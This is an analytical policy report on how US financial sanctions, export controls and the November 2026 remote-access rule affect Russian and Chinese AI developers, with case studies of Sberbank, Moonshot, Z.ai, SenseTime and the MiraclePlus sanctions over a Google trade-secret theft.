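GigaChat is not among the world's leading models, which come from American and Chinese companies. Part of the gap is older than the sanctions. In 2021 Sberbank's large Russian text model had 13 billion parameters, while OpenAI's GPT-3, released a year earlier, had 175 billion.

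Money is probably not the main obstacle to Sberbank's AI work. The bank's profit fell by more than three quarters in 2022, then reached a record of about 1.5 trillion roubles in 2023, its first full year under blocking sanctions. Its 2024 profit was around $17 billion. Sberbank pays about half of its profit to shareholders and could not match the largest American AI budgets, but it could afford many more chips if anyone were allowed to sell them. Its AI business also earns roubles from Russian customers and pays most of its staff in roubles, so it can carry on its everyday work without dollars.

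The loss of staff is a more serious problem. Russia's digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the country's total, had left that year. GAO's sources also expect the loss of skilled workers to slow Russia's long-term growth. Nobody has published a good count of how many of the people who left worked on AI.

A shortage of chips is the most likely explanation for most of the remaining gap. Sberbank's best supercomputer before the war, Christofari Neo, had about 800 Nvidia A100 chips. By 2025 the largest American developers had clusters of more than 100,000 newer chips. The United States banned the sale of advanced chips to Russia in February 2022, and Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said in 2023 that graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, were the hardest hardware to replace. Sberbank has presumably acquired more since then, but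 there is no reliable public figure.

A developer can train a large model despite a shortage of chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model with 671 billion parameters in about two months on 2,048 Nvidia chips, and Sberbank released one with 702 billion in November 2025. Having few chips is a bigger handicap for running many experiments, training models on long tasks or serving millions of users. Sberbank's GigaChat 4 37B is meant for customers with limited computing resources, which is consistent with a chip shortage in Russia, but developers everywhere release small models.

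Yandex, Russia's largest search company, is a rough comparison for Sberbank. The US did not place it under blocking sanctions after the invasion, but it also fell behind the leading AI developers, and it built one of its main 2025 models on a Chinese open-weight model. Both companies faced the same ban on chip sales and hired from the same shrinking pool of engineers. This suggests that blocking Sberbank's access to dollars added fairly little to the damage, although two companies are too few to measure the effect.

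## Where do foreign AI developers depend on dollars?

Sberbank sells its AI mostly to Russians and pays most of its engineers in roubles, so freezing its dollars did little to stop that work. A sanction would disrupt much more of the work at Moonshot, the Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models, because it trains on chips it rents in other countries and sells subscriptions around the world.

### Chips, rent, customers and capital

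Nvidia charges dollars for its chips, but a Chinese lab rarely pays Nvidia directly. It usually buys finished servers from a Chinese manufacturer, or rents time from a Chinese cloud company, and pays in yuan. An importer further up the supply chain pays in dollars. Sanctions on the lab would stop the importer's purchase only if the importer or its bank knew who would get the chips.

Export controls are a more direct obstacle. The United States doesn't let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, to Chinese companies. Since January 2026, the Commerce Department has considered applications to export some weaker chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) from its Bureau of Industry and Security. Deliveries to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad need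 a licence too, according to guidance the bureau issued in May (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

Renting computing abroad creates a much more direct need for dollars. For years US export controls covered shipping chips but not using them over the internet, so Chinese labs rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia that they could not import. Data centre operators often want dollars because they paid for the chips in dollars. Whether a lab has rented or bought its chips is sometimes disputed. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot in July of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and of using more of them in Thailand.

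Sales to foreign users depend on American companies even when nobody pays in dollars. Visa and Mastercard are American, and so are Apple and Google, which run the main app stores outside China. Blocking sanctions on a Chinese developer would require these companies to drop it, so a customer in Jakarta could not pay for its chatbot with a Visa card, even in rupiah. Apple and Google removed Sberbank's apps from their stores in 2022. Free downloads of open-weight models matter less to the developer's finances, because the companies that host and run the models usually keep the revenue.

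Investors are another source of dollars. Chinese start-ups have often raised money from dollar funds through a holding company in the Cayman Islands, but the US and Chinese governments are both making this harder. Since January 2025, US rules have forbidden Americans to invest in private Chinese developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a threshold the largest Chinese models have probably passed. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) describes how China intervened in the case of Manus, a Chinese-founded company that took American venture capital and moved its headquarters to Singapore. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus for $2 billion, but the Chinese government barred the founders from leaving the country and in April 2026 ordered the parties to abandon the deal.

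Selling shares in Hong Kong is a fairly safe alternative. SenseTime sold shares there even after Washington banned Americans from trading its securities. Full blocking sanctions would put this option at greater risk, because the international banks that arrange share sales there also have dollar business to protect.

### Comparing the developers

The ratings below are rough judgements based on company reports and press coverage. They estimate how much a developer would lose if it could no longer pay or receive dollars, not how likely the US government is to sanction it.

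| Developer | Computing | Foreign sales | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Low | Low | Low |
| Moonshot | High | High | Medium |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Medium | Low | Low |
| MiniMax | Medium | High | Low |
| Alibaba | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Tencent | Medium | Medium | Low |
| ByteDance | High | High | Medium |
| G42 (Abu Dhabi) | High | High | High |
| Mistral (France) | High | Medium | Medium |

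DeepSeek depends on dollars the least of the Chinese start-ups. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, paid for its early growth, and DeepSeek trained its best-known models on chips in China. It charges foreign programmers in dollars for access to its models, but its prices are so low that this income is probably small compared with its other resources.

Moonshot is near the other extreme. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for developing Kimi K3. Chinese media reported in February 2026 that Moonshot's overseas revenue had overtaken its domestic revenue. Moonshot has also raised dollars from investors, but Alibaba, one of its largest shareholders, could presumably invest yuan if foreign funds had to leave.

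Z.ai and MiniMax each raised more than $500 million by selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so their access to capital is similar, but their customers are very different. Z.ai earns most of its revenue in China, largely by installing models for businesses and public bodies. MiniMax made more than 70% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025, much of it from apps for talking to invented characters and making videos. Losing the American app stores would therefore be a serious problem for MiniMax but a minor one for Z.ai. Z.ai has also begun to replace foreign chips. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre with Chinese chips.

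The three large Chinese internet companies have more dollar business than any of the start-ups, but AI accounts for only part of it. Alibaba's shares trade in New York as well as Hong Kong, and in September 2025 it sold $3.2 billion of convertible bonds, mainly to pay for data centres. That was only about 6% of the 380 billion yuan that Alibaba had promised to spend on AI and cloud computing over three years, and the company could replace it with domestic profits. Tencent raised 9 billion yuan the same month by selling yuan bonds to investors outside mainland China.

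ByteDance, which owns TikTok outside the United States, reportedly earned about a quarter of its 2024 revenue abroad. It has American shareholders and has used a lot of computing in Malaysia. A freeze would cost ByteDance far more money than it would cost Moonshot. It would also hurt advertisers, shops and video makers in dozens of countries. The prospect of similar damage probably kept Huawei off the SDN List.

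G42, a developer and data-centre company in Abu Dhabi, depends heavily on the United States. Its home currency, the dirham, is pegged to the dollar, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024, and it needs American licences for its Nvidia chips. Mistral, in Paris, earns mostly euros, and its largest investor in 2025 was ASML, a Dutch maker of chip machinery. But Mistral also buys Nvidia chips, and in March 2026 it reportedly borrowed $830 million from a group of international banks to pay for them. Neither company could easily find other suppliers or lenders on the same scale.

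The developers most exposed to the dollar are often in friendly countries. Washington might be able to stop G42 within weeks through sanctions, but it would seldom need them, since it could withhold the next chip licence or call the company's partners at Microsoft.

### An illustrative budget

A hypothetical lab, resembling a Chinese start-up that trains abroad, runs 8,000 Nvidia B300 chips all year in a rented data centre in Malaysia. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a market index that put the price of a B300 at $7.19 an hour in late November 2026. At that price, the lab's bill is 8,000 × 8,760 hours × $7.19, or about $504 million a year, though a long contract would probably be cheaper.

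The lab also employs 500 people at an average cost of $200,000 and serves its Chinese users from data centres in China. The second half of the table covers the case where the lab moves all its training to Chinese chips and the same work costs 50% more, because the chips are slower and use more electricity. The 50% is a guess. The table's figures are in millions of dollars a year.

| Spending | Nvidia: needs dollars | Nvidia: payable in yuan | Chinese chips: needs dollars | Chinese chips: payable in yuan |
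|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and research computing | 504 | 0 | 0 | 756 |
| Computing for users in China | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Staff | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Data and software | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Marketing | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Offices and administration | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 559 | 255 | 55 | 1,011 |
| Share of spending | 69% | 31% | 5% | 95% |

The lab needs dollars for over two-thirds of its spending if it rents Nvidia chips abroad, and for about a twentieth if it uses Chinese chips. If it moved only half of its training to Chinese chips, the share would be 33%. The guess about the extra cost of Chinese computing affects the total bill much more than the dollar share. If the lab moved all of its training, the share would be 7% with no extra cost and 3% if Chinese computing cost three times as much. The total bill rises by $252 million in the table, and would rise by about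 $1 billion if the cost tripled.

A lab under sanctions might try to pay through a middleman before switching to Chinese chips. If it paid the 6% fee that Russian importers paid in 2024, its $559 million of dollar payments would cost an extra $34 million, far less than the switch. It would still have to find a data centre willing to take the money. Far fewer operators have thousands of Nvidia chips than sell machine parts, and each of them needs to stay on good terms with Nvidia and the US government.

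The table counts only the lab's own payments. If the lab rented the same Malaysian chips through a Chinese cloud company and paid in yuan, it would need almost as few dollars as with Chinese chips. Someone else would still be paying dollars for the Nvidia chips it used abroad. Such arrangements seem to exist. The Business Times mentions a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia, for Alibaba. Freezing a lab's dollars might therefore have little effect unless OFAC also targeted its cloud company.

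Chinese subsidies favour domestic chips, and Sun argues that American controls make the subsidies more powerful by leaving companies more dependent on the state. One development zone in Beijing repays 40% of a company's computing costs if it uses Chinese chips and 30% if it doesn't. Hangzhou pays 30% and 20%. But the Beijing scheme is almost irrelevant to a large lab because, according to Sun, it pays each company at most 20 million yuan, or just under $3 million. If the same limit applies at both rates, any company that spends more than 67 million yuan a year on computing gets the full 20 million whichever chips it uses. The invented lab spends more than fifty times that threshold. Subsidies might persuade a small company to switch to Chinese chips, but a shortage of Nvidia chips is a much more likely reason for a large one to switch.

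### Banks as enforcers of export controls

A bank may have to refuse a payment for chips or computing even if nobody involved is under financial sanctions. Z.ai, for example, has been on the Entity List since January 2025. If it buys Nvidia servers through a trading company in Kuala Lumpur without a licence, the bank that pays the trader may also break the law.

General Prohibition 10 of the export regulations forbids anyone to finance or service goods if they know that an export violation has taken place or is about to. According to Kelley Drye's *BIS Issues Guidance To Financial Institutions On Best Practices For Compliance* (2024), "knowledge" includes being aware that a violation is highly probable. A bank therefore can't protect itself by not asking questions.

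The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) said in October 2024 that it expected banks to check new customers against its lists, look again at payments that seem suspicious, and hold off on further business until they have an explanation. Davis Polk's *BIS guidance expands export control compliance expectations for financial institutions* notes that the guidance added no new regulation but implied much wider duties. The guidance also covers foreign banks. Paul, Weiss' *Commerce's BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Export Control Compliance* says it appears to be the bureau's first formal warning that it might take action against American and foreign banks for breaking export controls themselves.

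The Commerce Department wants banks' help because almost every export involves a payment. *New BIS Guidance to Financial Institutions on Best Practices for Compliance* (Abdelhady, 2024) cites an official's remark to that effect. A bank may notice that a company with no history in electronics has just received $30 million from a Chinese AI lab, even if customs officers miss the server in a falsely labeled box.

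The guidance is still much weaker than a place on the SDN List, which blocks every payment. According to K2 Integrity's *First Ever Targeted Guidance on Financial Institutions Compliance with Export Administration Regulations*, banks should check payments in real time against only some of the companies on the Entity List, and look for warning signs in other payments afterwards. A bank may therefore let through a payment from a lab on the Entity List and question it a month later, when the chips are already running. If the bank refuses the payment, the lab gets its money back and can try another bank.

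Until recently the guidance also had little effect on rented computing, because a bank that handles payment for a lawful rental isn't financing a known violation. New American controls on overseas data centres, which began on 19 November 2026, may change this. An operator now needs a licence to provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, and a bank that handles the rent for an unlicensed deal might be servicing chips that the operator uses unlawfully. Lawyers could dispute whether handling payment for a service counts as servicing the goods used to provide it. Banks may refuse these payments before that question is settled, since they have been cautious about payments that carry other legal risks. There is no good public evidence yet of how many they refuse.

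### Know your customer, but for computing

Banks must verify their customers' identities, a duty known as "know your customer". *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out computing power. A provider would check the identity of anyone using more than a certain amount, keep records, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile. The US government could then tell the provider to refuse some of those customers.

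Egan and Heim argued mainly that rented computing is easier to control than exported chips. Once a chip is in China, the United States can't take it back or see what it is doing. A cloud company knows how many chips each customer is using, because it bills for them, and can shut off access at any time. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers, partly because it could push China to build its own supply or rent elsewhere.

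The idea would also deal with a weakness of banks as enforcers. A bank sees names and amounts, but a data-centre operator knows what kind of chip a customer rented and whether it was training a model. But banks have decades of practice and large compliance departments, and they remember BNP Paribas' penalty. A new data-centre operator in Johor with one big Chinese customer has a strong incentive to accept whatever that customer says about itself.

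Parts of the proposal have since become law in a different form. The January 2026 conditions for exporting chips to China, published in the Federal Register, require the Chinese buyer to screen its customers and block those that export rules bar from remote access. The November controls similarly require data centres in other countries to check whether the companies they serve have Chinese owners.

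### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the new controls. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The data centre's operator also needs a licence if it later starts serving such companies. Officials decide applications case by case.

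"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Cornelißen puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's older H100 chips or 330 B200s. The invented lab, with 8,000 B300s, would have at least 24 times the limit. At the index price, renting 330 B300s would cost about $21 million a year, so the rule covers much smaller customers than Moonshot.

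The limit applies to computing speed, whereas Egan and Heim had recommended counting total operations. A customer can therefore do more work within the limit by taking longer. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of the 671-billion-parameter model it released in December 2024. That run would take roughly five months on 750 H100s, which are about as fast as the chips DeepSeek used. A lab could still train a model of that size without exceeding the limit if the data centre had no other large Chinese customers, but it would be well behind the leaders by the time it finished.

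A lab might also rent a little computing power from each of many data centres. The rule counts sites together if they share work and data as a single system, which should catch most attempts to train one model across several sites. Answering users' questions is easier to divide among separate sites, so a lab could still use small rentals for that.

A data centre that was already providing significant computing to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or it may face restrictions on future exports. An operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips will take that threat seriously, but one that has all the chips it needs and a profitable Chinese customer might not. Morrison Foerster also says that the bureau makes "contestable" claims about whether earlier deals of this kind were legal, so some operators may worry about penalties for those deals.

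The rule does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social network or products for an online shop. This exempts a large part of ByteDance's and Alibaba's foreign business, although a data centre may find it hard to prove that the chips it uses to rank videos aren't also training a chatbot.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of smuggling. American companies' data centres are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The requirement followed the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing to Chinese customers and that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained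 that the Commerce Department acted too late against the company.

The Treasury wrote the new rule with the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The department that runs US financial sanctions thus chose an export control to limit Chinese access to computing. Its reasons aren't public. One practical advantage is that the rule covers every Chinese company at once, without OFAC having to list any of them, and doesn't affect their ordinary payments.

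### The delays at Moonshot and Z.ai

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that both companies were having trouble, citing unnamed people familiar with them. The Business Times carried the report, and Constantin and Cornelißen add some details.

| Developer | Delay | Cause, according to the sources | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5, planned for November 2026, did not appear | Partly safeguards against distillation | Yes |
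| Z.ai | Release slips from the end of the year to early 2027 or later | New limits on overseas computing | Not yet |
| Moonshot | Slower work on its models | Safeguards against distillation | Yes, by an unknown amount |
| Moonshot | Gap between major releases grows from six months to a year or more | Complete loss of overseas computing | Not yet |

OpenAI and Anthropic have added safeguards that make it harder to collect their models' answers in bulk and train on them. Anthropic said in September that it had connected more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot. Moonshot has since begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead, so the safeguards may have delayed its distillation without ending it.

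The dates also suggest that distillation has so far been a larger cause than computing. Z.ai can't have missed a November target mainly because of a rule that began on 19 November and lets existing services continue for 90 days. The rule may have affected its plans a little earlier, since the industry expected some of the changes, but the sources describe only the rule's possible future effects. "Partly" also allows for ordinary problems. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Z.ai's latest release, and developers often finish large models late.

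While its flagship was delayed, Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and says it performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is right, the delay may hurt Z.ai less than it appears to.

For Moonshot, the doubling from six months to a year is a worst-case forecast. Officials could grant some licences, and the company is trying to rent more computing in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. But European data centres with Nvidia chips come under the same rule, so they can help only if they get licences or stay below the limit. Moonshot's insiders also have some reason to stress the danger, because a foreign obstacle would conveniently explain a late model. Still, the forecast is plausible because Moonshot trained its last major model largely abroad. If it is right, Kimi K4 would arrive around the middle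 of 2027.

Larger companies report similar trouble. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028. An analyst at the research firm Counterpoint blames American chip controls for the slowdown, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Both companies have ample cash, so they are more likely short of chips than money.

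Payment sanctions caused none of these delays. The sources describe models that became harder to copy and computing that may become harder to rent, not banks returning money or OFAC freezing it. (Washington's financial measures against particular AI companies are a separate matter.) The delays show how much some developers depend on foreign computing, but they aren't evidence that cutting off dollars slows AI development.

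A freeze might add less to the November rule than its severity suggests, because both would hit the same spending. If the rule ended the hypothetical lab's rental in Malaysia, the lab's need for dollars would fall from $559 million a year to $55 million without any action by OFAC. A freeze would then mainly threaten the lab's foreign sales. It would matter more for a lab that rents small amounts of computing from many data centres, because the November rule allows rentals below its limit, while blocking sanctions have no minimum size.

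## What financial sanctions have AI developers faced so far, and what is proposed?

The United States has not frozen the dollars of any leading Chinese AI developer. Sberbank has been under a full freeze since 2022, but OFAC listed it because it is a Russian state bank, not because of its AI models. When Washington has used financial sanctions over AI itself, it has picked smaller targets or milder measures. Most of the evidence about how a company like Moonshot would cope with a freeze is therefore indirect.

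### SenseTime sells shares without Americans

OFAC banned Americans from trading SenseTime's securities on 10 December 2021, the day the company was due to set the price of its new shares in Hong Kong. OFAC accused it of developing facial recognition that could pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. SenseTime denied this, postponed the sale and ten days later issued a new prospectus that excluded American buyers.

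It sold 1.5 billion shares at HK$3.85 each, for about $740 million. Before the ban it had offered the same number of shares at HK$3.85 to HK$3.99, so it raised at most 3.5% less than it had hoped. Nine large investors, most of them linked to the Chinese state, had promised to buy $450 million of the shares before the ban and raised this to $512 million afterwards, more than two-thirds of the sale. One state-backed fund took $200 million.

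SenseTime may not have needed to exclude Americans from its share sale. The securities ban covers only the companies that OFAC names, and OFAC had named a subsidiary, SenseTime Group Limited, rather than the parent selling the shares, SenseTime Group Inc. But SenseTime excluded Americans anyway because the rules could have changed after the sale.

SenseTime's shares rose 7% on their first day of trading. Six months later, when early investors were first allowed to sell, the shares fell by almost half in one day. Revenue dropped from 4.7 billion yuan in 2021 to 3.4 billion in 2023. Sales of surveillance and traffic systems to Chinese cities roughly halved in 2022, which accounts for all of that year's decline. The ban is a poor explanation for the lower revenue, because it didn't stop anyone from buying SenseTime's products.

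SenseTime then moved into generative AI, which brought in nearly two-thirds of its revenue in 2024. It was still making heavy losses, so it sold new shares four times between June 2024 and December 2025. These sales raised around HK$10 billion ($1.3 billion), considerably more than the original listing, but at lower prices of HK$1.20 to HK$1.80 a share. The lack of American demand may explain some of the drop, though years of losses would have pushed the price down anyway.

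OFAC put the same ban on three other Chinese facial-recognition companies a week after SenseTime. One, CloudWalk, raised about 1.7 billion yuan in Shanghai in May 2022. In 2024, another, Megvii, gave up its plan to list there. A Chinese AI company seems able to survive a ban on American shareholders as long as the state or local investors want to fund it.

### The first use of PAIPA

The State Department first used PAIPA in February 2026, more than three years after the law took effect, to sanction Operation Zero, its owner and an affiliate. Operation Zero is a Russian company that buys and resells ways of breaking into phones and computers. It had used cryptocurrency to buy eight stolen hacking tools from Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor who had taken them.

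On the same day, the Treasury put them on the SDN List under its powers against malicious cyber activity, so PAIPA added little to that case except a precedent. The second case, in October, was the first that relied on PAIPA alone and the first about AI.

### A Google engineer and his start-up

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The pages described the chips and systems Google uses for AI computing. Ding was meanwhile discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Prosecutors said he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying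 Google's technology.

Police arrested Ding in March 2024. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August, finding too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government (EconoTimes, *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft*, 2026). The judge sentenced him to 12 months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing to restore the espionage convictions (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his theft conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

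On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four Chinese investment entities: the management company of MiraclePlus, two MiraclePlus funds and a company that belongs to one of those funds. MiraclePlus is a Beijing investor that funds and coaches start-ups, much like Y Combinator in California. Ding advertised his experience with Google's internal systems when he applied to its programme, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026).

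### Did MiraclePlus invest?

The State Department accuses MiraclePlus of giving Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake, and of giving Ding a stage to promote the company. MiraclePlus replied the next day that it had not invested in Zhisuan. It also said that OFAC had listed it without any prior contact and that it hoped the sanctions would be lifted soon (TMTPost's *奇绩创坛回应被美国制裁*).

A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *VC机构奇绩被美国制裁* (2026), gives evidence for both sides. China's company register lists Ding as Zhisuan's only shareholder, and the entry has not changed since he founded the company in October 2023. But the American court file contains an investment agreement, dated 20 November 2023, in which MiraclePlus's second fund promised 5.026 million yuan (about $700,000) for 7% of Zhisuan, which would value the company at around $10 million. The two facts are consistent if the fund signed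 but never paid, a possibility Huxiu also raises. In that case, the "significant support" might have been only a place on a course and a chance to appear on stage.

Huxiu also objects that money promised in November 2023 can't have supported a theft that began in May 2022. But prosecutors said that Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer in December 2023, after the agreement and less than two weeks before he resigned from Google. The State Department also has a broader argument that the investment helped Ding profit from what he had taken. It would still have to show that Zhisuan's business depended on Google's secrets, and it has published little about that.

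Two features of PAIPA make it easier to sanction investors. The law covers thieves only if they acted "knowingly", but that word is missing from the provision on people who give significant support. An investor who did not know where a founder's technology came from could therefore be sanctioned. PAIPA also doesn't require a hearing. MiraclePlus was not a party to Ding's criminal case and had no chance to answer the accusation before OFAC published its name.

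### The five prohibitions

OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists the same five measures for each of the MiraclePlus funds. All five are financial, and the law requires at least five. The examples in the table are invented.

| Measure | What it forbids | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | All dealings with the fund under US jurisdiction, except importing goods | An American company buys a start-up and pays the fund for its 7% stake |
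| Loans | More than $10 million of credit from US financial institutions in any 12 months | A New York bank lends the fund $12 million |
| Foreign exchange | Currency deals under US jurisdiction in which the fund has an interest | A New York bank changes the fund's dollars into yuan |
| Bank transfers | Payments under US jurisdiction in which the fund has an interest | A German investor's dollars pass through New York on their way to the fund |
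| Equity and debt | Purchases by US persons of significant amounts of the fund's equity or debt | An American pension scheme buys a large share of the fund |

The first measure, the freeze, would stop every example in the table by itself. The other four add almost nothing while the freeze is in force, but they could matter if the US government later lifted it as a concession and kept the rest.

OFAC put the five entities on its Menu-Based Sanctions List, which is separate from the SDN List. Huxiu stresses that this is much milder than a full listing. The difference is small for Citibank, which has to freeze the money either way. The listing is milder for foreign banks, which don't risk their own dollar accounts just by keeping MiraclePlus as a customer.

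OFAC also issued two general licences, which are standing permissions that anyone can use. The first allows the transactions that OFAC's cyber sanctions rules permit, such as paying a lawyer. The second gives people until 19 January 2027 to wind down their dealings with MiraclePlus, the three related entities and companies they majority-own. EconoTimes points out that the second licence does not cover Zhisuan, so anyone under US jurisdiction had to stop dealing with Ding's company at once.

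### A dollar freeze on yuan funds

OFAC's entries for the two funds give the aliases "Miracle Plus RMB Fund I" and "II". RMB stands for renminbi, China's currency. The funds raise renminbi in China and invest it in Chinese companies, so most of their property is probably in China, where OFAC can't freeze it. MiraclePlus also manages dollar funds, which have more to lose, but OFAC did not list them.

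OFAC was following the evidence, since the agreement in the court file named the second yuan fund as the investor. The first yuan fund does not appear to have been part of the deal, and OFAC links it to the case through the management company the two funds share. That company is also under sanctions. If it also works for the dollar funds, their American investors will want to know whether they may still pay its fees. Chinese investment firms increasingly use separate teams and brands for their yuan and dollar funds, according to Huxiu's *美元基金回来了* (2026), which may help MiraclePlus.

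No published figures measure the sanctions' effect on MiraclePlus or the start-ups it backs. The sanctions are only seven weeks old, and the wind-down licence has six weeks left to run. Foreign-currency funds for Chinese investments raised about 60 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, over 90% more than a year earlier, and many of the new investors came from the Middle East and South-East Asia. These figures predate the sanctions, so they are useful mainly as a baseline for later comparison.

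MiraclePlus has invested in more than 500 young companies. Sanctions on it would freeze very few of them, if any, because it usually takes a single-digit percentage stake, far below the threshold in OFAC's 50 percent rule. But an American company that later wanted to buy one of these start-ups could not pay a sanctioned fund for its shares without OFAC's permission. The start-up might first have to get the fund to sell its stake to someone else, and the fund would have little reason to sell cheaply.

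Over-compliance by American companies could affect start-ups sooner. According to Huxiu, when Washington restricted American investment in Chinese technology, some American companies sent their Chinese partners long questionnaires and suspended work with firms that the rules didn't cover. A start-up with American customers may now get similar questions about MiraclePlus, though one that sells only in China can probably ignore the issue.

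The sanctions might also deter other investors, which could be their main effect. A firm that runs dollar funds has good reason to question a former Google engineer closely before investing, though one that deals only in yuan has much less to fear. Seed investors also make small investments quickly and seldom inspect a founder's code, so even a cautious one might not have caught Ding.

### Export controls on larger companies

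Washington has so far preferred to use export controls against larger companies. In November 2026 it added Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary, to the Entity List, but both companies can still receive dollars. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba's AI Boom Meets NVIDIA Scandal* (2026) reports the listing alongside a 53% rise in Alibaba's cloud revenue, but that rise was for the quarter that ended in September, before the listing.

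Alibaba has faced a different kind of financial pressure: a shareholder sued it over what it had told investors about its ties to Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. Such a suit is possible because Alibaba's shares trade in New York, and it doesn't require a decision by OFAC. Moonshot and DeepSeek don't run this risk because they have no publicly traded shares.

DeepSeek's case shows that even an export control can be hard to impose on a prominent developer. According to a June 2026 report, US officials had approved adding the company to the Entity List but were holding back the decision. The most likely reason is diplomacy, because the US and China had been observing a trade war truce since late 2025. The US government had similarly held back over Huawei in 2019.

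The listing might not have changed much for DeepSeek. It already can't buy Nvidia's best chips, and it needs few dollars. Americans could still have downloaded its models, because the Entity List only restricts what people send to a company. If Washington hesitated over a measure this modest, it presumably wouldn't freeze DeepSeek's dollars unless relations with China got much worse.

### Bessent's threat

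In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the prospect of sanctions over distillation in connection with Moonshot, the most direct threat against a leading developer. Anthropic had already said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

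A threat from Bessent deserves more attention than one from most officials because he oversees OFAC, and Moonshot has a lot to lose. But the threat does not seem to have stopped Moonshot, which reportedly went on to distil Google's and Meta's models. Perhaps its managers did not believe Bessent, or thought falling behind was the bigger danger. Moonshot may also have become more careful in ways outsiders can't see.

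Cutting off dollars would do little to prevent copying through distillation, because distillation is cheap. In September Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot. If the average answer was 2,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and a million tokens cost $25, the answers would have cost about $1.2 million. Answers ten times as long would have cost about $12 million. Both the length and the price are guesses, but the total would have to be many times higher to be a serious expense for Moonshot. Anthropic already refuses to serve Chinese companies, and in February it described resellers who get around this by spreading requests over thousands of accounts. These resellers could also make payments on Moonshot's behalf. A sanction would have to work as a punishment, by taking away foreign sales and computing worth more to Moonshot than the copied answers.

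### From stolen files to copied answers

The case against Ding was about as strong as such cases get. Investigators had the files, the dates and a jury's verdict, but the US government still took 31 months from his arrest to sanction his company. Distillation is harder to prove, and Nasz Dziennik's *USA* (2026) notes that its legal status is less clear than that of ordinary theft.

The evidence comes mainly from the American developers' own logs. A developer can see when thousands of accounts send similar questions in a pattern that looks like data collection, and it can try to trace them through payment details and internet addresses. It may well be right about who is behind them, but it competes with the company it accuses, and outsiders can't check its records. OFAC can use classified or confidential information and does not have to meet a criminal court's standard of proof. This makes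 it easier for OFAC to act but harder to correct its mistakes, as the argument over MiraclePlus's investment shows.

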